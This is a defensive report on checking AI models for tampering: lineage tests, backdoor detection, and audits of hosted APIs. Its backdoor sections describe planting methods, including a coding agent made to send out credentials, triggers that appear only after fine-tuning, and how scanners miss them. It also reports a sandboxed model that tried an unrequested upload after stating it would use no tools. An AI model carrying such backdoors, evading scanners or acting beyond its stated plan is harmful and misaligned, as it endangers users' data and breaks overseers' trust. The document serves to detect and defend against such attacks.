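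An exact match does not rule out every attack. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally and turn harmful only after quantization. An honest compressor would then produce the harmful file, and anyone who repeated the work would get the same file. Similarly, a hash of the importance matrix shows which matrix the compressor used but not whether someone designed it to do damage. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's conversion on CPUs, and methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not give repeatable results.

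### Checking a random sample of blocks

A verifier can also recompute a random sample of blocks instead of the whole file. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≈ 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. If the attacker has altered 0.1% of the blocks, each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on an untouched one. The chance that all k checks miss is therefore about 0.999^k. This falls to 5% when k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,995, so roughly 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the attacker.

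The number of checks needed depends on the share of altered blocks and hardly at all on model size. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights, so 3,000 checks cover about 0.01% of it. But if the attacker altered only 100 blocks, the verifier needs about 810,000 checks, and if the attacker altered only six, the verifier needs to check about 39% of the file.

Sampling therefore works against crude tampering but is nearly useless against careful tampering. It also requires that an honest rebuild reproduce each block exactly, because otherwise a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. The attacker must not know in advance which blocks the verifier will pick. If the developer published only a hash of each complete file, the verifier must download the whole original to confirm that it has the right weights, and a full rebuild is then usually the better choice.

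### Lineage tests for models without records

Many models have no recorded parent to rebuild them from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, and nobody verifies the parents that the others name. Lineage tests instead compare models' weights for similarities that suggest shared ancestry. They work because training starts from random weights, and fine-tuning usually changes the trained weights only slightly.

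HuRef, a peer-reviewed method from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, builds on this. One of its scores measures the angle between two models' weights, with each model's weights taken as one long list of numbers. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir calculate it from samples of the weights. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The insurer could run this test on its own copy after downloading a small part of each file.

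A score like this should be compared with scores for unrelated models, because people disagree about how high it must be to show that one model derives from another. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on a different weight measure. Huawei denied copying, and Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

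*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a test that has a known rate of false alarms. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Similar units in two models trained from separate random starts would therefore share positions only by chance. The test pairs the most similar units of the two models and checks whether the units in each pair occupy the same position. With only ten units, every pair would match by chance about once in 3.6 million trials, and a perfect match is far less likely with thousands.

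Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models and identified all 69 that were related. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training. The test also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral descended from Llama 2.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, an open-source tool from April 2026, lets people test a model's lineage without writing their own software. It compares two models or searches for a model's relatives among about 150 base models.

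The kit begins with an architecture screen, which compares the models' configuration files: how many layers they have, how wide those layers are, and so on. If the designs match closely enough, it reports a confirmed match without considering the weights. Otherwise it combines five signals from the weights into a score between 0 and 1. Cisco describes them as follows:

- Embedding geometry. A model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, its embedding. The kit compares how selected embeddings relate to one another, a pattern that survives fine-tuning.
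- Embedding sizes. The spread of large and small embeddings reflects how often words appeared in the training data.
- Normalization layers. These small layers keep numbers in a workable range, and fine-tuning barely changes them.
- Layer energy. The overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last, and separate training runs produce different curves.
- Direct comparison of weight values in a sample of layers.

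Cisco tested its toolkit for verifying model lineage on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 not. The toolkit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. Its precision (the share of reported matches that were real) was 98.1%, and its recall (the share of related pairs it found) was 94.6%. It recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy.

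Cisco attributes all four of the kit's errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. But the precision figure implies that one of the four was a false match between unrelated models, which such changes wouldn't explain. Cisco also tested the kit on its own benchmark and used the same 111 pairs to weight the five signals, so accuracy on unfamiliar models may be lower.

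The architecture screen deserves some suspicion because, under Cisco's own definition of provenance, a shared architecture is not evidence of descent. Different teams often use the same design. The screen doesn't always produce false matches, since the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent imitation. Even so, an auditor who sees "confirmed match" should check the score from the weights before accusing anyone.

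In a later study, *Models don't have passports*, Cisco's researchers skipped the screen and used only the weight score to examine NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They found each model's 15 closest relatives in a catalogue where 12.0% of the models were Qwen. Qwen models made up 20.9% of the closest relatives of Nemotron models with a documented Qwen base, and none of the closest relatives of those based on Llama. Chang and colleagues treat such similarity as evidence of lineage, not proof.

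### Finding the parents of a merged model

People also make models by merging, which usually means taking a weighted average of several models' weights. If a weight is 0.50 in one parent and 0.60 in the other, and the merge takes 70% from the first parent, the merged weight is 0.53. Bin Adil and Aamir reverse this calculation by sampling about half a million weights from each kind of layer and finding the proportions, adding up to 100%, that best reproduce the merged model.

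The parents of a merged model are usually fine-tuned from the same base and therefore almost identical, which would make an ordinary fit unstable. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base from every model and fit only the differences. On one merge with a published recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The method can only identify parents that the investigator included as candidates, and a merge is harder to recognize after further training.

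### How lineage tests fail

Distillation is the largest gap in tracing models to their source. A developer can train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate an existing model's answers. The student may pick up much of the teacher's behaviour, including its faults, but it inherits none of the weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) found that its test scored distilled students near zero, the same as unrelated models.

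Whether that is a failure depends on what "derived from" means. Thakur and Khoury count a distilled student as unrelated, and so do Zhu and colleagues. Cisco counts distillation as descent, even though a test based on weights can easily miss it. A contract that forbids models "derived from" a source should therefore specify whether this includes distillation.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also shuffle its units after training. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it defeats the basic test of Zhu and colleagues. Their second test compares two sets of signals inside each layer that any shuffle must move together. It still identified the parent model after they retrained single layers from scratch, but unlike the basic test, it doesn't have a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Thakur and Khoury's score also withstands shuffling, though their controlled language-model experiments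 used models with only about 30 million weights.

Heavy further training can weaken a model's resemblance to its source even when no one intends to deceive. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in two weight-based scores, including the one from HuRef, on some fine-tuned models. Many tests also give the same score whichever model is treated as the source, so release dates and documents are needed to establish which model was derived from the other.

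For the insurer, the most important limit of a lineage test is that it doesn't detect tampering. A 4-bit copy with a backdoor in a few thousand weights would still score about 0.998 against the original. The test can detect that a file is an entirely different model, but only an exact rebuild shows that the compressor changed nothing else.

### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, launched the coding model Composer 2 and credited its performance to the company's own training. The announcement didn't mention that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer then noticed an internal identifier referring to Kimi in a response from Cursor's API, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

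Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. Composer 2 still descends from Kimi even if the other three quarters came from later training.

Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* puts Cursor's revenue at about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, and says the name appeared nowhere in Cursor's interface.

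Moonshot said that Cursor's use was authorized under a commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, and did not accuse Cursor of a breach. Whether that arrangement waived the display requirement depends on its terms. A Cursor co-founder acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake and promised clearer credit in future. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later published its training recipe, including the Kimi base, and used the same recipe for Composer 2.5.

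No lineage test could have exposed this, because Cursor hadn't released Composer 2's weights. A company that buys a model without access to its weights has to rely on the seller to disclose its ancestry, preferably as a term of the contract. The insurer has a similar duty for its own agent, because conditions from the original licence may still apply to its fine-tuned copy. Conditions based on revenue can also affect companies that don't sell AI. If a licence like Kimi's counted the insurer's household policies as the product, the insurer could easily reach the threshold of $20 million a month.

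## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

A model with a fully documented ancestry can still contain a backdoor. The developer may have planted it, an intruder may have reached the training cluster, or an engineer may have unknowingly fine-tuned the model on a dataset that someone else had tampered with. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Backdoors can also enter through pretraining data. Anthropic found that the same number of poisoned documents works about equally well on small and large models. The insurer therefore has to test how its model behaves, even though no published test can show that a model has no backdoor.

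### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and its score is an average over ordinary inputs. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no benchmark contains.

Suppose an insurer's claims model has a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears by chance in one honest claim in a million. If the insurer tests the model on 5,000 old claims, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000, or about 0.5%. If one did, the insurer would see a single wrong approval among 5,000 decisions and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

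Attackers also mix clean examples with the poisoned ones, so the model learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent and its benchmark score stays up.

### What it costs to plant one

ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026) describes a backdoor that the security company planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. An abliterated model is one altered so that it no longer refuses requests, and many people download such models without checking what else has changed. ProjectDiscovery connected the backdoored model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model made the agent download and run a program that sent the project's credentials to the researchers.

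The backdoor worked on all 50 triggered test prompts, and the model handled all 50 normal prompts correctly. With only 50 trials of each kind, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, but an attacker doesn't need the backdoor to work every time. The project cost under $50. In an earlier trial on a model with 1.5 billion weights, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 made the backdoor work 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the run. Accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99% or above.

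The model contained only the web address of the harmful program. Whoever controls that address can replace the program months after the model has passed its tests.

Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep used just ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. An agent's permissions wouldn't stop this attack, because the agent is supposed to write code.

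*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, from February 2025, describes an experiment closer to the insurer's business. When used to detect fraud and phishing, the model confidently classifies any email from the author's domain as safe. Adding this backdoor took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU.

### BadEngram and the memory of newer models

Some newer models keep part of what they have learned in a large lookup table. Short sequences of words in the input select entries from the table, and a gate controls how much each entry contributes to the model's calculation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in the lookup mechanism of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights. They left the table unchanged and retrained only the weights that connect it to the rest of the model, which make up 0.019% of the total.

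The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. On 115 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the altered model gave harmful answers 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from another set, AdvBench, the figures were 64.0% and zero. The unaltered model rarely complied with the trigger present (3.5% on HarmBench and zero on AdvBench), so the change in the weights caused the effect. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original 87, a difference well within chance.

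A backdoor that fails half the time is still useful to anyone who can try again. A fraudster could simply file a second claim.

### Backdoors that appear only after adaptation

The insurer fine-tunes its model after downloading it, and some backdoors stay inactive until the victim adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for image classifiers. The victim adapts the classifier by prompt learning, which for images means keeping the weights fixed and learning a border of pixels to add around every picture. The attacker simulates this step while planting the backdoor, so the trigger, a small white square in the corner, works only on an adapted model.

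Before adaptation, the backdoored model put triggered images in the attacker's chosen class 0.10% of the time, which matches both the clean model's rate and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. After adaptation, the rate was close to 99% in several tests. For the attack to work, the attacker needs a fair idea of the victim's task, and the victim has to match old classes to new ones as the provider recommends. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

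Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, achieved something similar with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, which is closer to what the insurer does. They planted a backdoor, then trained the model to suppress it before release. When the victim fine-tuned the model on clean data, the backdoor returned, with success rates of up to 97%. An older attack's success rate had fallen from 99% to zero when the victim retrained every layer, so it had been reasonable to hope that fine-tuning would erase a backdoor. In one test on satellite images, the attacker and the victim used different datasets, and the trigger still made the model misclassify 87% of images from other classes as the attacker's chosen class.

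Both studies used image models, so their success rates may not apply to a claims agent. They still give the insurer a good reason not to rely on a test of the model as downloaded.

### Six defences against BadBone

Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on their own backdoored models. Three are meant to detect a backdoor and three to remove it.

| Defence | Method | Result against BadBone |
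|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for an outlier | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons, then reconstructs a trigger from the suspicious ones | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers on 400 clean and backdoored models | Nearly all the classifiers flagged the two largest models; between 2% and 40% flagged each of the other four |
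| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data to erase the backdoor | On one model the attack still worked 99% of the time, and accuracy fell from 91% to 82% |
| CLP | Tries to remove the backdoor from the weights | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Tries to remove the backdoor from the weights | Didn't stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 14%, where guessing would give 10% |

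Scanning a model after adapting it is sensible, but it mostly failed when Yang and colleagues ran all three detectors on adapted models, in which the backdoor was active. Help Net Security's explanation for the clean ratings, that users scan the model before they adapt it, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Jin and colleagues got similar results with seven defences. Six were unreliable or badly damaged the model. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected and repaired the backdoor, but it works only on the CLIP family of image models.

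Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes an August 2026 study by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic look at whether defenders can remove a backdoor from a tool-calling language-model agent without knowing the trigger. Vaughan calls the results encouraging but incomplete. Jin and colleagues suppressed a backdoor, but fine-tuning restored it, so a defender who suppresses one should test the model again after any further training.

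### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse starts with an output that an attacker might want and searches for the smallest change to the input that produces it. A language-model version would search for a phrase that makes the claims model answer "approve" regardless of the claim's contents.

This assumes that the defender can guess what the attacker wants. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* makes this assumption explicitly, giving its defender the weights and the attacker's objective but no access to the training data. The insurer could easily guess "approve", but would be less likely to think of "refuse claims from these four postcodes". The search also has to separate planted phrases from merely persuasive ones, since even a clean model is more likely to approve a claim that mentions a police report.

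The method also assumes that the trigger is a specific phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports an experiment with "concept triggers", in which the model responds to a combination of many small cues about its situation. A search for a string of text would not find such a trigger. Concept triggers are harder to train than a fixed phrase, but AISLE's researcher planted the same backdoor in five open models, with one small fine-tune for each, and reports the same outcome in every model validated.

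### Inspecting activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. A scanner can check them for unusual patterns. This method assumes that a trigger affects the model differently from ordinary text.

The most promising scanner for language models comes from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It examines attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word influences the next one. Microsoft found that triggers leave a distinctive attention pattern, which a scanner can look for without knowing the trigger phrase in advance. The insurer could use such a scanner because it has the model's weights.

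However, an attacker who knows about the pattern can train the model to avoid it. A trigger spread over many small cues, like AISLE's, would also be hard for the scanner to detect. ABS, which also starts from unusual activations, missed every BadBone model.

### Comparing with a trusted relative

If the insurer has a trusted copy of the model, it can compare that copy with the model being tested. Exact comparison works very well against tampering after release. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks a model against the publisher's signed list of hashes. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, which left every entry in the table unchanged.

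Comparison is much weaker for fine-tuned models. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, and the size of a change is little evidence of its purpose. The insurer could instead give both models the same claims and look for different decisions, but this finds a backdoor only if one of the claims contains the trigger. The trusted copy also has to be clean, because if the developer planted the backdoor, both models have it and comparing them will not reveal it.

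### Auditing by interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a model cause a given behaviour. Fogel and colleagues did this on a small model with 14.2 million weights, where their attack worked 96.6% of the time. When they left the trigger in the input but replaced the values the model retrieved from its memory with clean ones, the success rate fell to 0.15%. Closing the gates had almost the same effect. Copying the memory's outputs from the backdoored model into a clean one reproduced the 96.6% success rate.

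This is a convincing account of how the backdoor works, but an auditor would struggle to repeat the analysis. Fogel and colleagues knew the trigger and had a clean version of the model. They also didn't run the same analysis on the 176-billion-weight model.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. If the insurer's hub runs the scanner on 10,000 models, it will probably flag the one that is backdoored, along with about 100 that are not. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

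(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

or a little under 1%. On the 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean nearly 33,000 clean models flagged.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the insurer scans only models that already look suspicious, and one in 100 of those has a backdoor, about 49% of the flagged models are backdoored. At the original rate of one in 10,000, a model flagged by two equally good scanners has a 47% chance of being backdoored. This assumes that the scanners make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they look for the same pattern.

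A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000, but only if the 95% detection rate applies to that kind of backdoor. Neural Cleanse detected none of the six BadBone models, so a clean result from it would provide no reassurance against that attack.

Buyers should also ask how a vendor measured its false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the vendor has to scan about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

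### An upload that nobody asked for

Strange behaviour doesn't prove a model has a backdoor either. In October 2026 Cohere reported that it had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, a pattern that security software uses to recognize attacks. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, after writing in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, which blocked the connection.

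Alibaba makes the model, and many people wondered whether it had a backdoor. The security company Check Point replayed the incident 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026), cutting off the recorded command just before the destination and letting the model complete it. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor designed to send data to one server would presumably have produced the same destination much more often.

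Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, points out that every replay starts after the model has begun the upload, so the replays don't show how often the model would attempt one on a fresh task. Wes says the evidence shows an unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until somebody investigates further. That seems right, because the insurer can cut off an agent's network access on much weaker evidence than it would need to accuse a developer of sabotage.

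### A test procedure

1. List the harms that matter. For the claims agent these are false approvals, wrongful refusals and customer data leaving the company. Trigger reconstruction needs a list like this to know which outputs to search for.
2. Test the model as downloaded. Run at least one scanner designed for language models, and save the model's answers to a fixed set of claims.
3. Repeat both tests after fine-tuning, and again after any later compression or merging. Each of these steps produces a new set of weights, and the earlier results don't carry over.
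4. Test the deployed configuration, with the same tokenizer, chat template, instructions, tools and serving program that customers' claims will pass through. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* reports backdoors in chat templates, tested across 18 models and four serving programs. A test that supplies its own template would miss them. ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoor on the coding agent's real instructions and tools, so a test in a plain chat window might also give a misleading result.
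5. Change one detail at a time. Take a few hundred ordinary claims, vary the name, postcode, date or a phrase, and see whether the decision changes when it shouldn't. Set the system clock forward as well, because a trigger can be a date that hasn't arrived yet. This can reveal a trigger that isn't a fixed phrase, though only if somebody thinks to vary the right detail.
6. Run these tests in a sandbox that blocks and logs all outgoing connections. A claims model has no reason to contact an unknown server, so a single attempt justifies stopping the deployment until somebody has explained it.
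7. Record what was tested and what was not. The record should contain the hashes of the files, the scanner and its version, the configuration, the number of claims and the results. It should then list the gaps, such as languages nobody tried, tools that were switched off during the test, and types of trigger that the scanner can't detect. Somebody with the authority to accept those gaps should sign it, and reopen it when researchers report a new kind of attack.

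## Checking a model that is reached only through an API

Many companies use language models through an API (application programming interface), sending text to another company's servers and getting text back. They never receive the model's files, so they have nothing to hash, scan or rebuild. Suppose the insurer stops renting GPUs and instead pays a hosting company to run the developer's open-weight model. The host could save money by running a more heavily compressed copy, or by sending some of the claims to a smaller model, and the insurer would still receive plausible decisions. The insurer can hold the host to a contract and test the answers it receives.

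### Contracts and pinned versions

The contract should name the model's exact version and numerical precision, forbid the host from passing claims to anyone else without consent, and require notice before any change. That notice should cover the serving software as well as the weights, because a software fault can change the model's answers even when the weights stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and stopped the software from choosing the most likely next words. Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and made obvious syntax errors in code.

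OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer model versions with fixed names, alongside aliases that move to a newer model when one comes out. For example, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Customers can pin a version by writing its fixed name into their software, but the pin lasts only until the provider retires that version. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and Google promised two weeks' notice before moving a "latest" alias. Customers can't see whether the weights behind a fixed name have stayed the same, so they have to trust the provider not to change them.

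Many customers also buy through a broker that picks a host for each request. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that a broker can bill for one model and send the request to a cheaper one. In their proposed system, the customer's software, the broker and the host sign a record each time a request passes between them, so that an auditor can check the bill against the work. With signed receipts from the host, the system handled 94% to 107% as many requests as an ordinary service. A receipt shows only what the host stated, so remote attestation is stronger evidence of what the host ran.

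### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Worries about unannounced changes grew in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that can't recognize primes scores 100% if it always answers "yes" and zero if it always answers "no", so the test had measured a change in GPT-4's default answer.

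Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 non-prime numbers, and the figures became 84% and 51%. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 51%, but 84% is well above that, so a change in the model's default answer probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

A change in a model's default behavior can do harm even if the model is as capable as before. For example, if a claims model starts answering "refuse" in doubtful cases where it used to answer "refer to staff", customers lose money.

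### A two-sample test

A two-sample test compares outputs from two sources and estimates how often chance alone would make them differ as much as they do. The insurer would take one sample from the host and the other from a reference it trusts, such as the developer's published weights run on the insurer's own machine. For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's API.

One-word answers are enough for a cheap version. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100 and found that they have strong favourites. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Suppose the insurer puts this question to the reference and the host 100 times each, with these invented results:

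| Answer | Reference | Host | Difference in share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 37 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 57 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 73 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The squared differences add up to a distance of 0.26. To see whether chance could produce this, the insurer randomly splits all 200 answers into two groups of 100 and recalculates the distance. It does this a thousand times. The distance between random groups averages about 0.015 and would almost never reach 0.26, so the host is very unlikely to be running the same model with the same settings.

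This is a simplified form of the test that *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) recommends. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so the recommended test counts how many positions in two answers match. The distance is large if answers from one source match each other more often than they match answers from the other source.

The test becomes much weaker if the host sends only one request in ten to the other model. Every difference in the table then shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the sum of their squares shrinks to a hundredth, or 0.0026. Chance alone produces a sum of about 0.013, so the test would usually miss the substitution. However, about four of the host's 100 answers would be 73, which the reference never gave.

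### What audits caught and missed

Gao and colleagues first tried their test on models they had altered. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% against alterations such as quantization, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One endpoint's answers differed about as much as those of a model from another company. That doesn't prove that anyone swapped a model, because compression or unusual settings can also change the answers.

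*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them. The audit used LLMmap, a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

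In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A cheating reseller has little reason to do that, so some of the mismatches may be the tool's errors.

LLMmap also failed to detect a serious drop in accuracy. It correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Whatever the cause, a matching fingerprint did not mean that customers got the performance they expected.

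Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the hosts' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The same method can give clues to a model's ancestry without access to its weights, which could help in cases like Composer 2. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its answers were as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are to each other. This suggests a shared ancestry but doesn't prove it, since the method also placed an NVIDIA model built on Llama closer to Qwen than to Llama. The method excludes models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off.

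For partial substitution, the best results come from *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026). Its method looks for individual answers that don't fit the claimed model, like the 73s in the example. It calculates how improbable each answer is under that model, adjusts for the host's settings and counts the answers that are still highly improbable. With 200 requests, 10% of them sent to the substitute, the method had at least a 69% chance of raising an alarm in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and request type tested. Two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, had no chance of raising an alarm in the same conditions. On 26 honest endpoints, the method's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

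The method almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. Even with a quarter of requests diverted to it, the alarm rate was at most 7%. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models.

Compression is another weak point. Endpoints that openly served 4-bit weights passed Mei and colleagues' test on short answers almost every time, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that fingerprinting misses quantized substitutes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detection depends on the model and the question. It also gives a formula for the number of requests an audit needs:

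m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that the host diverts, q is the chance that an answer to a diverted request is recognizable as a substitute, and δ is the risk the auditor will accept of missing the substitution. If the host diverts 10% of requests, 30% of the answers to those requests are recognizable, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk, the audit needs about 100 requests. If only 3% are recognizable, it needs about 1,000.

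A host that recognizes audit requests can send them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this as one way to evade detection. The insurer should therefore mix its test questions into ordinary traffic and change their wording each time.

### Re-running a sample of outputs

If the weights are public, the insurer can also take some of the host's answers and check whether the model the host says it runs would have produced them. Submitting the same claim to a trusted copy and comparing the texts is unreliable, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even with randomness switched off. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times this way on the same model, produced 80 different answers.

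The host's copy of a model and a trusted copy can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding, which also makes training impossible to repeat exactly. Rounding varies with the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and that order depends on the GPU's type, its software and how many other requests it is processing. Suppose the trusted copy gives "refuse" a score of 7.31 as the next word and "refer" a score of 7.30. On the host's GPU, slightly different rounding puts "refer" ahead. Every later word depends on that one, so the two answers soon have little in common.

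Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by feeding the host's answer into the trusted copy instead of generating a second answer. At each word, they check how far the copy scores the host's choice below its own top-scoring word. In the example the gap is 0.01, which rounding can easily explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The auditor averages the gaps over many words and compares the result with gaps from machines that run the model as claimed.

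When randomness is on, the auditor also needs the host's random seed, the number from which the software generates the randomness. With the seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and about 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly. An auditor who doesn't have the seed can send test requests with randomness off, which already works for any hosted open-weight model.

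Smaller deviations are harder to detect across different hardware. With one Qwen model on two types of GPU, the method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness. Running the model faithfully on different serving software produced about as large a difference from the reference as deliberately reducing the precision of the model's working memory. The customer therefore has to decide which differences it will accept, and the contract should name the permitted hardware and serving software. If the model is closed, only the developer or an auditor it admits can re-run it.

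### The supplier's power over the model

A supplier can keep every promise about versions and still control what a model refuses to do and who may use it. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over this control reached two US courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

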